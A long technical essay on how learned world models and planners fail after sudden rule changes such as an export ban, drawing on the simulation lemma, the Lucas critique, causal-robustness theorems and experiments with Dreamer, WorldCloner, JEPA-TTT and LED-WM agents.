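Unlike the bans in Semi-Sim, a real export ban is likely to be of a kind that isn't in the training data of a firm's world model. A world model trained on the factory's records from before the ban predicts that the old supplier will deliver 1,000 parts over the next ten weeks, enough to run the line at full speed. But the supplier delivers nothing, and the factory has only the 300 parts in stock.

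Suppose the engineering time to qualify the substitute costs as much as 40 parts. The table shows the output of two plans over ten weeks, minus that cost.

| Plan | Prediction of the pre-ban model | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ordering from the old supplier | 1,000 | 300 |
| Also start qualifying the substitute now | 960 | 500 |

The model ranks the first plan 40 parts ahead of the second, although the second is better by 200. This error occurs even if the model's figures for the stock, line speed and six-week qualification period are correct.

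### How much an error in the dynamics can cost

The standard result on this question is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024) restate and improve it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The lemma compares the real environment with a model that has the same states and actions. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The value V of a decision rule is its expected discounted total reward, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and V̂ is the value the model predicts.

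The model can be wrong in two ways. Let ε_R be its largest error about a reward. Let ε_T be its largest L1 error about the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of all next states. An L1 error of 0 means that the probabilities match, and the maximum of 2 means that the model gives no probability to anything that can really happen. For every decision rule,

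|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

To derive this, let E be the largest error in the predicted value of any state, and look one step ahead. The immediate reward adds an error of at most ε_R. The model also puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and since the values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), this adds at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). Even from the right next state, the later predictions can be wrong by up to E, which counts as γE after discounting. So

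E ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γE

and solving for E gives the lemma. The factor 1/(1 − γ) enters twice because a wrong next state can affect all later rewards, and because the model can make the same error again at every step.

Suppose the factory's reward is the share of the line's capacity in use each week, and γ is 0.9. Running at full speed forever is then worth 10. If the model's rewards are correct and its L1 error is 0.02, the bound is 0.9. If the error is 2, the bound is 90, which is uninformative because the quantity it bounds always lies between 0 and 10.

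Lobel and Parr traced this absurd figure to the derivation, which lets the model misplace the same probability again and again until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead tracked how far the real and predicted distributions overlap. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a tighter bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

| Largest L1 error | Original bound | Tighter bound |
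|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 |

No smaller bound holds in general, and the example that proves this has a close equivalent in trade. If a supplier has a 1% chance each week of stopping for good and a model leaves out this risk, the L1 error is 0.02, and the model predicts a value of 10 when the true value is 9.17. A model that ignores the risk of a ban therefore loses little accuracy as long as no ban happens.

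After the ban, the model predicts that the factory will still have 300 parts next week if it keeps ordering, but it will actually have 200. The predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so the L1 error is 2. The tighter bound allows a value error of up to 9, which guarantees only the first week's reward. The factory does somewhat better than this worst case because its stock lasts three weeks, giving a value of 2.71, but the model's prediction is still 7.29 too high.

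The lemma is pessimistic in one respect, because it uses the largest error for any state and action, while the ban changes the result of only one action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that depends on the model's error on the recorded data and on how far the planned decision rule departs from the one that produced the data. Both versions require the model's error in the current environment, even for a factory that keeps ordering as usual and so doesn't depart from past behaviour at all. A firm that tests its model on old records it had set aside may measure an error of 0.02. That figure is correct for the environment before the ban, but it can't be used to calculate the bound that applies today.

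### Why planning seeks out errors

The lemma covers every decision rule, but a planner chooses the one with the highest prediction, which favors rules the model overestimates. Suppose ten plans would each yield 500 parts, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. The highest prediction will average about 577 parts. With a hundred plans, it will average about 625. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching more plans tends to turn up a larger overestimate. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

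*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in terms of rankings. Let J(π) be the true value of decision rule π and Ĵ(π) its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two decision rules, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The two plans in the factory's table meet this condition. Under this definition, accuracy alone does not determine whether a model is safe. A model that overestimated every plan by 200 parts would be inaccurate but would still rank the best one first.

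The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the planner can adjust its decision rule freely. A decision rule that chooses partly at random consists of probabilities, which the planner can raise or lower by small amounts. If a small adjustment improves the rule according to the model but worsens it in reality, the model has misranked the rules before and after the adjustment. Such an adjustment exists for every model unless the model ranks all decision rules in their true order, or all rules are worth the same either in the model or in reality. This remains true when the planner considers only nearly optimal rules. The theorem does not settle whether a model can be exploited when the planner chooses from a short list of fixed plans, such as "start in week 1" and "start in week 4", and a model may well rank these correctly.

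The misranking may also be too small to matter. The paper therefore asks when a model can't misrank two rules by more than a tolerance ε on both sides. With δ = ε_T/2, this is guaranteed if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, or one week's full output, an L1 error of 0.02 gives a safe horizon of 11 weeks, which covers the factory's ten-week plan. The horizon falls to about four weeks with an error of 0.2 and two weeks with an error of 2. Since qualification alone takes six weeks, the pre-ban model has no guarantee for the decision that matters.

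Ordinary tests may not reveal that a planner is exploiting a model's errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes robot planners that used a learned reward, so its evidence concerns reward errors, though the mechanism is the same. For a task with a drawer, the learned scorer was 88% accurate on data held back from training, but its rankings of the plans that the planner proposed had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Another scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. The world model can't be relied on to flag bad plans either. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats some failed plans as inputs that happen to cause errors in the model, and finds that released latent world models can't detect them.

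More powerful search doesn't always lead a planner to exploit more of a model's errors. In the simulated navigation tasks of *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners overestimated their reward by nearly the same amount, and adding a gradient-based optimiser produced no evidence of extra exploitation. The paper attributes the shared overestimate to how the researchers fitted the values.

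#### When the familiar action is the wrong one

Most research on exploitation assumes that a model is wrong about situations that were rare in its training data. The usual defence is to make the planner avoid those situations. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions one such method, MOReL, which treats actions with very uncertain results as if they led to a dead end. Dreamer 4 uses a milder form of this defence, a penalty for departing from the players' recorded behaviour.

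This defence could do harm after a ban. Ordering from the old supplier is the most familiar action in the factory's records, and qualifying a new one is probably among the least familiar. A cautious planner would keep ordering from the supplier that can no longer ship. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a model that is wrong from a planner that doesn't account for the model's uncertainty estimates. In the factory, a planner that accounted for these estimates would still fail, because the model's estimated uncertainty about the old supplier is low.

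The same weakness may affect checks on whole plans. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes to certify a world model only if no single fixed action seems likely to beat the planner by more than a set margin. The estimate of how much a fixed action could beat the planner allows for the model's error on its training data. If those data predate the ban, a model could pass this test and still recommend a supplier that delivers nothing.

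### The Lucas critique

Someone could correct the pre-ban model by setting the old supplier's deliveries to zero. But the ban also changes how other firms behave, and this is where Robert Lucas's argument applies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was writing about the models with which economists advised governments. In simplified form, they looked like this:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

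Here y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's choices, e is a random disturbance and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists kept the function F and θ fixed and put in different values of x.

Lucas objected that F and θ describe the decisions of people and firms, who take account of the policy they expect. If the policy changes, their best decisions change, and so does θ. Even a perfect estimate of θ under the old policy would therefore be wrong under the new one. So good short-term forecasts aren't evidence that a model can compare policies, and neither is a world model's low error on held-out records.

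His best-known example is the relation between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm takes part of the rise for stronger demand for its own product. Output then differs from its trend by

k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and expected inflation is 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and in the records output consistently rises by half a point for each extra point of inflation. A government that relies on this relation may choose 4% inflation permanently. Once firms expect 4%, the formula gives 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, and output returns to trend.

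The substitute supplier's records could mislead the factory in the same way. They may show that the supplier has always shipped 60 parts a week to a customer who orders 60, but it did so while other buyers could still use suppliers in the banned country.

Lucas argued that behaviour can change too quickly for the model to remain useful for even a few weeks. When people know that a tax surcharge is temporary, for example, they immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income. Likewise, buyers may rush to place orders on the day a government announces a future ban.

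The critique applies only to behaviour, not to the stock balance or the length of engineering tests. It also gives no estimate of how much behaviour will change. Some Keynesian economists doubted that it explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and evidence is likewise needed to determine how a particular ban affects a particular supplier.

### What robust agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes must have learned the causes and effects in its environment. This result seems to support world models as an answer to shocks.

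- A finite set of variables describes the environment. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and each variable has a probability given its direct causes.
- The agent makes one decision, knowing some of the variables. Its decision doesn't affect any variable in the environment that affects the outcome.
- No single decision is best under all circumstances.
- The agent does well after every local intervention on the environment and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes or transforms a variable without regard to the others, for instance by setting deliveries to zero. "Doing well" means that the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible.
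- The agent is told which intervention has taken place and gets no further training.

The second assumption allows tasks such as diagnosis and forecasting but excludes ordering parts, since an order changes the stock. It also excludes Markov decision processes in general. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, a later conference paper, extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment and identifies conditions under which one robust agent's decisions reveal the full causal model.

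#### The proof idea

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an importer is deciding whether to insure a shipment. Insurance doesn't affect whether the shipment arrives. An insured shipment is worth 0.5 whether or not it arrives, while an uninsured one is worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher wants to find p, the probability of arrival under a ban.

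The researcher tells the agent that the ban will apply with probability q, and that otherwise the shipment will certainly arrive. Without insurance, the expected payoff is qp + (1 − q). An optimal agent starts to insure when this falls below 0.5, which happens at

q = 0.5 / (1 − p)

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.2. (If p is above 0.5, the agent never switches, and the researcher has to compare the ban with a shipment that is certain to fail.) The researcher then repeats the procedure without the ban. If the probability of arrival differs between the two cases, the ban affects arrival.

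Other interventions reveal the causes of the ban, then the causes of those causes. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that an agent can't keep control of an outcome under all disturbances unless it accounts for everything that affects it. For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, an optimal agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the outcome. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, reconstruction errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be lost. The general-agents theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes a fixed environment, requires less causal knowledge.

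#### What doesn't follow

The theorem assumes that an agent is already robust and implies something about what the agent has learned. It does not show that a planner with a learned world model will be robust.

Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after a known intervention. The model must include the relevant common causes, and the planner must know what the intervention changed. A model can predict well without being causally accurate. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a lever that opens a door, which switches on a light. The reward depends on the door, but an ordinary learned model may conclude that it depends on the light as well. The mistake is harmless until somebody changes the wiring. In the factory, every order that the old supplier's software confirmed may have arrived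 before the ban. A model could learn from this that confirmation leads to delivery, and keep predicting deliveries if the software still confirms orders after the ban.

More records of the same kind won't correct the model. If the data contain no bans, they are consistent both with bans stopping all deliveries and with bans stopping none. Two models could make opposite predictions about bans and still get the same score on every test drawn from those records. Richens and Everitt make the general point that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strong its incentive.

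The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the information in a causal model, but a language model could in principle hold that information in the same weights it uses for everything else. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute over a separate world model either. Present planners are also far from meeting its premise. They did much worse when Singh and colleagues changed a single assumption.

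### How a learned model might survive the change

The simplest remedy is to keep training the model on new results. How well this works depends on how much weight the old records keep. Suppose 510 of the factory's 520 past orders arrived, and the model estimates the chance of delivery as the share of all orders that have arrived. After the ban, the estimate would fall to 50% only after 500 missed deliveries, or nearly ten years. If each new week instead counts for 20% of the estimate, the fourth missed delivery brings it well below 50%. By then the substitute can no longer deliver anything within the ten weeks. The planner could respond to a smaller drop, but then it might also start qualifying the substitute after one late lorry in a normal year.

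Lucas saw the same trade-off in economic forecasting. Forecasters who kept adjusting their models to recent errors made good short-term predictions, but they could learn nothing from this success about the long-run effect of a policy.

#### Training across many regimes

A better remedy is to train the model on many government policies, including bans, quotas and tariffs. If the training data include bans, the two models that disagreed about bans no longer get the same score. Lucas proposed a version of this remedy when he described the government's behaviour as a rule with parameters λ and recommended estimating θ(λ), which describes how people's behaviour varies with the rule. Roboticists do something similar when they train a controller in simulations with randomly varied physics.

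Data is again the obstacle, because the factory would need either other firms' records or a simulator with assumptions about how firms respond already built in. Records of real bans are also hard to interpret, because governments often impose bans when a product is already scarce. A model might attribute a shortage to the ban when the shortage had begun earlier.

Another proposal changes what the model learns from its existing data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that better analysis can't improve the simulation lemma's dependence on the horizon, and concludes that progress has to come from the training objective. Its minimax objective trains the model to be accurate for the decision rules on which it would otherwise do worst. This should reduce exploitation in a familiar environment, but it can't supply facts about a ban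 that are missing from the data.

#### Conditioning on the rule

A model can also take the government's rule, λ, as an input, much as Nguyen and Lee's LED-WM takes a game's manual. This matches the robust-agents theorem's assumption that the agent knows what has changed.

Conditioning still requires varied training, because a model trained on only one value of λ will respond arbitrarily to a new one. Lucas added the condition that people's behaviour becomes predictable when they and the forecaster understand the new rule in the same way. A licensing system with published criteria comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Lucas saw no reason to expect accurate forecasts of the effects of one-off measures, and an overnight ban by a government that has never used one before looks like such a measure.

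#### Changing one part

The remaining reply is to build the model from separate parts, one for each mechanism, so that a shock requires changing only the part it affects. Economists tried this soon after Lucas's paper. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* kept existing models of the American economy but let people's expectations respond to the new policy. In the factory, separate parts would predict the stock, the progress of qualification and each supplier's deliveries. Setting the old supplier's deliveries to zero would correct the predictions from 1,000 and 960 to 300 and 500, and the planner would choose the right plan.

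Latent world models don't usually divide up this way. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) describes their internal variables as often entangled and only weakly aligned with real causes, so there may be no single part that represents the old supplier. The paper proposes adding a module that arranges the variables in a causal graph, and reports that the same kinds of model generalise better with the module than without it.

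Even a correct causal structure doesn't guarantee quick recovery. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared two models of a pair of variables, one with the arrow from cause to effect and the other with it reversed. When an intervention changed the cause, the correct model adapted faster by a large factor. But the factory's orders cause its deliveries, and the ban changes how deliveries respond to orders, so the correct model may not have the same advantage there.

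Modular models also depend on someone knowing which part to change. The notice of a ban shows that the old supplier's deliveries need to be changed in the model, but not whether the substitute supplier's deliveries will fall too. The corrected model could therefore choose the right plan but still overestimate how much that plan will produce.

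## Experiments on world models when the environment changes

Experiments as well as theory support the argument that a world model can mislead after a shock. Researchers have changed the rules of trained agents' environments and measured how long the agents took to recover. Dyna, an early agent that revised its model as it acted, adapted to changes in small navigation tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) treats this as early evidence from a narrow setting. Later experiments use grid worlds, video games and simulated robots. Agents in these environments get far more practice than a factory would allow, so how they fail is more informative than how quickly they recover.

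### Keys and lava

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared three agents that are now dated. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, trains its actor entirely inside its learned world model. PPO has no world model and learns only from real steps. WorldCloner, which the paper introduced, combines PPO with a world model made of editable rules.

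Each WorldCloner rule consists of a condition, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent stands at the locked door with the yellow key and tries to unlock it, the door opens. After a single result that contradicts a rule, the system narrows the rule's condition to exclude that case and writes a new rule for it. After two failed predictions in a row, WorldCloner flags the environment as changed and resumes learning. It then retrains its decision rule on 60% real and 40% simulated steps.

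The agents learned tasks on eight-by-eight grids until their performance levelled off. At the 50,000th episode, the researchers changed one thing without notice. (The published graphs mark the change at step 10,000 because, according to Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), they start 10,000 steps before it.) The table gives the number of real steps each agent needed to recover, averaged over three runs.

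| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |

For the first two changes, the agents with a world model needed at most about half as many steps as PPO to adapt. DreamerV2 adapted faster than WorldCloner when the key changed and matched it when the lava became deadly, though both agents' results varied a lot between runs. DreamerV2 needed hundreds of times as many updates to its decision rule as WorldCloner, but these updates use computing power rather than experience in the real environment.

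WorldCloner could correct its rule about the yellow key almost immediately, yet it took nearly a million steps to recover. It still had to discover by exploration that the blue key worked, and its neural network had to unlearn the old route. A factory that recalculates its plan with a solver wouldn't have to unlearn the old plan, but even after learning that its old supplier delivers nothing, it would still have to find a substitute.

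### Why a new opportunity goes unnoticed

After the lava became safe, DreamerV2 trained for another 2.5 million steps without finding the shortcut. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the actor avoided lava in every rollout. The longer route still reached the goal, so the agent collected no experience that contradicted the model. An agent is less likely to discover a new opportunity, which usually lies somewhere it has learned not to go, than a new barrier on its usual route.

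PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their behaviour still varied slightly, but even they took more than 25,000 steps to react. Their step counts for this change are less reliable than those for the other changes. Balloch and colleagues define recovery as reaching 95% of the final score, which would be about 0.94 here. Both agents already scored 0.97 before the change, so the researchers must have counted these steps in some other way.

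Deliberate exploration doesn't always solve the problem. Balloch compared plain PPO with ten methods that encourage exploration, and some of them never found the shortcut. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, adapted fastest to the changed key but failed to find the safe lava. DIAYN, which combines randomness with deliberate variety, found it. According to Balloch, a shortcut doesn't lower an agent's performance, so the agent isn't pushed to explore.

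For a factory that depends on the banned supplier, the ban is a barrier, and the planner sees evidence of it every week because its orders bring nothing. Lifting the ban is a shortcut, which the planner can miss. Suppose the factory has been running on 60 parts a week from the substitute when the old supplier becomes free to ship again. A model trained during the ban predicts that an order to the old supplier will bring nothing, so the planner never places one and never learns that the ban has ended. No missed delivery reveals the mistake, and the factory loses 40 parts a week for as long as this continues.

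Governments usually announce the end of a ban, so a planner that reads notices should learn of it. But officials may start granting licences without announcing it. Asking the old supplier every four weeks whether it can ship would limit the loss to about 160 parts, plus whatever the factory loses while waiting for the first delivery. Asking is also safer than placing a trial order, which might be illegal.

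### Detecting a change from prediction errors

A world model can act as an alarm, because its predictions become worse when the rules change. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built such an alarm for DreamerV2. It uses the prior p and the posterior q, which a Dreamer model already computes before and after it processes each new input. The alarm sounds when

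KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ] > KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | h₀) ] − KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ q(zₜ | h₀, xₜ) ]

where h₀ is a blank history. The left side is the model's surprise, or how far the new input moves it from its expectation. The right side measures how much the input helps a version of the model with no memory. Suppose the surprise is 2 and the terms on the right are 10 and 3. Since 2 is less than 7, there is no alarm. If a missed delivery raises the surprise to 9 and changes the right side to 10 − 6, the alarm sounds. The researchers don't have to choose a threshold, which would require some idea of what changes to expect.

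The experiments used agents trained in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Each agent then ran for 300 episodes in altered versions of its environment. In the unaltered environments, the new alarm's false-alarm rate was at most 1%, while RIQN, an earlier detector, averaged 28% on the robots and 31% on Atari. The new alarm detected almost immediately when the cars in the game Freeway froze. It took 90 to 113 steps to detect an increase or decrease in the damping of a four-legged robot's joints, and the underlying surprise score separated changed from unchanged behaviour barely better than chance. A total ban resembles the frozen cars, because deliveries fall from 100 to zero, while a substitute that begins to deliver slightly less each week is more like the change in damping.

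The alarm can also go off because something is new to the agent, even if it hasn't changed. In one grid world, a detector that should have reacted to a disabled goal often reacted to the back of a door, which the agent had never had a reason to look at. The detector was right 49% of the time, and 91% of the time after the agent had trained from both sides of the door. Similarly, a factory's first order from a new supplier might set off an alarm although no rule has changed.

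Even a perfect alarm of this kind can go off only after a result comes in. If the first missed delivery at the end of week 1 triggers it, the factory can start qualification in week 2 and use 480 parts over the ten weeks, compared with 540 if it acts on the notice. The alarm would not go off when the ban is lifted.

#### When the surprising input is wrong

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) used the same signal to protect agents from faulty sensors. In its driving simulations, an agent with several sensors relied on the combination that had the lowest surprise under its world model. An agent with one sensor rejected an input when the model's error in reconstructing it was more than five standard deviations from normal, and continued from the model's prediction. These agents coped better with glare, jitter and other noise than agents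 that did not filter their inputs. However, at least one sensor always worked in the tests with several sensors.

Unlike noise, which only corrupts the agent's information, a rule change alters the world itself. If the warehouse scanner breaks and records no deliveries, the planner should keep its prediction of 100 parts. After a ban, the same record is correct, and a filter that rejected it would leave the planner counting on parts that never arrived. Choosing the least surprising source could be just as harmful. If the old supplier's software still confirms orders, its confirmations will match the pre-ban model better than the empty loading bay does. To tell a broken scanner from a ban, the planner would have to check several independent records, because a broken scanner affects only one of them, while a ban should also show up in the physical stock count and the carrier's records.

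### Relearning from the right experience

An agent that has met a change still has to retrain its world model, and Dreamer agents normally do this on a uniform sample of everything they have stored. Soon after a change, nearly all of that experience is out of date. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, instead made the agent train more often on experiences that it had seldom used or predicted badly. The priority of experience i is

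pᵢ = cβ^vᵢ + (|Lᵢ| + ε)^α

where vᵢ counts how often the agent has trained on that experience and Lᵢ is the model's latest error on it. With the researchers' settings, c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, the first term falls by 30% with each use. After ten uses it is about 280, so the second term, which grows with the error, has more influence.

In one test by Kauvar and colleagues, a version of DreamerV2 designed to explore spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena before a ball appeared. It took ten times longer to touch the ball than when the ball had been there from the start. With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than without it. In another test, which resembles the lifting of a ban, the researchers waited 500,000 steps before removing restrictions on how simulated bodies could move. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 had an average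 return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

Those agents had at least some experience of the new possibilities to learn from. Curious Replay can't replay an order the planner never placed, so it wouldn't by itself find a new supplier whose arrival was unannounced. Kauvar and colleagues also note that they didn't design the method for changes in reward, and a simple tariff would change only the reward.

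#### Keeping or discarding old records

Tests on DreamerV3, a newer model, show a similar weakness. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated body walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. One agent kept training on all its experience, another continued with a new dynamics network, and a third kept only the latest 10,000 stored transitions. The table gives the average return between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change.

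| Change | Keep everything | Replace the dynamics network | Discard old experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old experience led to faster recovery than replacing the network, though both ended at about the same return. Neither came close to the return of about 900 before the change, but a body may be unable to walk as well under doubled gravity. When Yang increased gravity by only half, the result reversed. The agent that kept everything recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its old experience levelled off at about 716. These results come from one walking task, with three runs that started from the same trained agent.

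In the main comparison, the software triggered each response at the known moment of the change. Yang tested automatic detection separately, on doubled gravity. The detector converts the model's prediction error into z, the number of standard deviations above its recent average, and updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

It reports a change when S exceeds 8. If the error jumps to 4.5 standard deviations above average and stays there, S reaches 4, then 8, then 12, and the third reading triggers the alarm. The real detector took 200 to 1,000 frames to report the change and gave no false alarms before it. If readings came weekly, the factory would use up its whole stock by the third.

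If the planner discarded every old record after an export ban, it would lose what it knows about everything the ban leaves unchanged, along with what it will need when the ban ends. In Kauvar and colleagues' arena, clearing the stored experience made the model's predictions much worse when the environment returned to its earlier state, whereas Curious Replay caused no detectable forgetting. The factory should set aside only the old supplier's delivery records and keep them for when the ban ends.

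#### Updating a model that plans

All the Dreamer agents in these tests had to retrain an actor as well as a world model. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a planner that searches for actions at each decision, so they had no actor to retrain. They trained a JEPA model on 3,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments, then altered how actions worked, for example by delaying their effects. After the change, they updated only the network that predicts the next state and kept the encoder and the network that scores states fixed.

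Over 500 episodes in the altered environments, the prediction error fell by an average of 83%. The planning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.267 for the model without updates to 0.678 at its best. The planner improved on all eight changes. In the researchers' examples of model exploitation caused by a change, the old model predicted a higher score for the plan that did worse in reality, while the updated model ranked the two plans correctly.

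This is better evidence for learned world models than the DreamerV2 comparison, because the model is newer and the planner uses its corrections immediately. But Zhang and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and assume that the task and the observations don't change. Updating the predictor can't restore a detail, such as the supplier's country, that the encoder has learned to drop.

### Imagined rewards

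A planner can exploit errors in its world model even when the environment stays the same. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) measured this in DreamerV3 on a maze task with very rare rewards. After 500,000 steps, the average reward was 1.50 in the agent's rollouts but 0.030 in its stored experience, and its real return was below 0.05. With frequent rewards, the gap almost disappeared. These figures are provisional because they come from a single unreviewed preprint.

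Khassanov reports that the ratio of imagined to real reward reaches about 50 at 500,000 steps, but it was already 50 at 100,000 steps according to the published averages. The absolute gap between imagined and real reward grew, while the divergence between the model's prior and posterior fell from 1.00 to 0.15. An alarm based on that divergence would not have gone off as the predicted rewards became increasingly inflated.

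Khassanov proposes using the fall in divergence as an early warning, since it came about 50,000 steps before the gap and correlated strongly with it. But Zollicoffer and colleagues' detection experiments show that surprise also falls during normal training, and any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will correlate. A simpler check is to compare predicted with actual rewards. For the factory, that would mean comparing the parts each plan predicted with the parts delivered, every week instead of once a year. Khassanov's claim that three remedies together would shrink the gap fourteenfold is also a model's estimate, and no experiment has yet confirmed it.

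### Reading a description of the new rules

A planner that can read the notice of a ban shouldn't have to wait for prediction errors to learn about it. The closest learned equivalent is LED-WM, Nguyen and Lee's DreamerV3 agent that reads a game's manual. In the game, the agent collects a message from one object, takes it to another and avoids an enemy. The manual describes each object's role and movement, for instance that a ferry is an enemy and is chasing the agent. The model compares each object's name and movement with the manual's sentences and attaches the matching description to that object on its map.

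The table compares LED-WM with CRL, a method that reads the manual without a world model and counteracts misleading associations between objects and roles.

| Test games | LED-WM wins | CRL wins |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest games, with new combinations of objects and roles | 100% | 88% |
| New roles, but the same combination of movements as in training | 97% | Not reported |
| New combinations of movements | 52% | 76% |
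| Five objects instead of three | 35% | 32% |

LED-WM generalised well to new wording and new roles, but lost much of its advantage when the dynamics differed from those in training. In the third test, the agent had trained on only one combination, with one object chasing, one fleeing and one standing still. A different method, which has no world model, won 95% of these games after practising on easier ones, so the games were winnable with the information available.

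Training on varied dynamics helped. In a related set of games with many combinations of movements, LED-WM scored between 1.15 and 1.31 on new games. For comparison, an agent that won every one of the simplest games scored 1.5. LED-WM beat an earlier language-conditioned world model in all three tests, including two with new dynamics. Dynalang, which reads the manual but doesn't explicitly match sentences to objects, won almost no games. A purchasing model would likewise need varied notices in training, and it would have to work out which suppliers a new notice covers.

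Nguyen and Lee also trained the agent further on rollouts that the model generated from the new manuals. This extra training should have helped if the rollouts represented the new dynamics well. The average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451 in games with familiar movements. It rose from −0.11 to −0.01 in games with five objects, but there the variation between runs was larger than the gain. They published no such result for games with new combinations of movements, where it would have been most informative.

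### The price of each remedy

| Remedy | Experience after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training DreamerV2 | 530,000 to 1,050,000 steps | Recovers from two changes, misses the shortcut |
| Edit rules and retrain (WorldCloner) | One observation per rule, then 83,000 to 1,070,000 steps | Recovers from all three changes |
| Replay surprising experience | 250,000 steps | About four times DreamerV2's return |
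| Discard old experience | 30,000 to 90,000 frames | About half the return before the change |
| Update only the predictor (JEPA-TTT) | Up to 500 episodes | About 2.5 times the planning score |
| Read a manual (LED-WM) | None | Wins 52% of games with new movements |

Steps in different environments aren't equivalent, so the remedies can't be ranked precisely from the table. Even the forms of retraining that need fewer steps would take too long for a factory that makes one decision a week. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a learned controller needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in a physical model car, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the physical one. At one step a week, 10,000 steps would take 192 years.

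Stock figures are simpler to model, but even in an empty grid world, WorldCloner's rules needed about 2,000 steps to become almost perfectly accurate. At one step per weekly order, that would take 38 years. Adapting by reading a notice requires no experience after the change, but LED-WM first needed between 1 and 20 million training steps.

### Testing text alone

LED-WM's results don't show whether text alone can update a learned model, because the agent also observes how the objects move and may learn part of the dynamics from that. A cleaner test would measure the model's first forecast after it reads a notice of a rule change, before it receives any results under the new rules. The model could train on tariffs, quotas and delays across many suppliers, along with the notices that announced them, and then be tested on its first notice of a total ban.

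Separate copies of the same model should receive the correct notice, no notice, or a notice about a different supplier. The correct notice should cut forecast deliveries from the banned supplier to nearly zero and leave the other forecasts almost unchanged. The notice about a different supplier should change that supplier's forecast instead. If both notices had the same effect, the model would be reacting to the word "ban" without connecting it to the right firm. The experiment should also count how many missed deliveries the copy without a notice needs before its forecast is as accurate as that of the copy with the correct notice. This would show how many weeks of experience the notice replaces.

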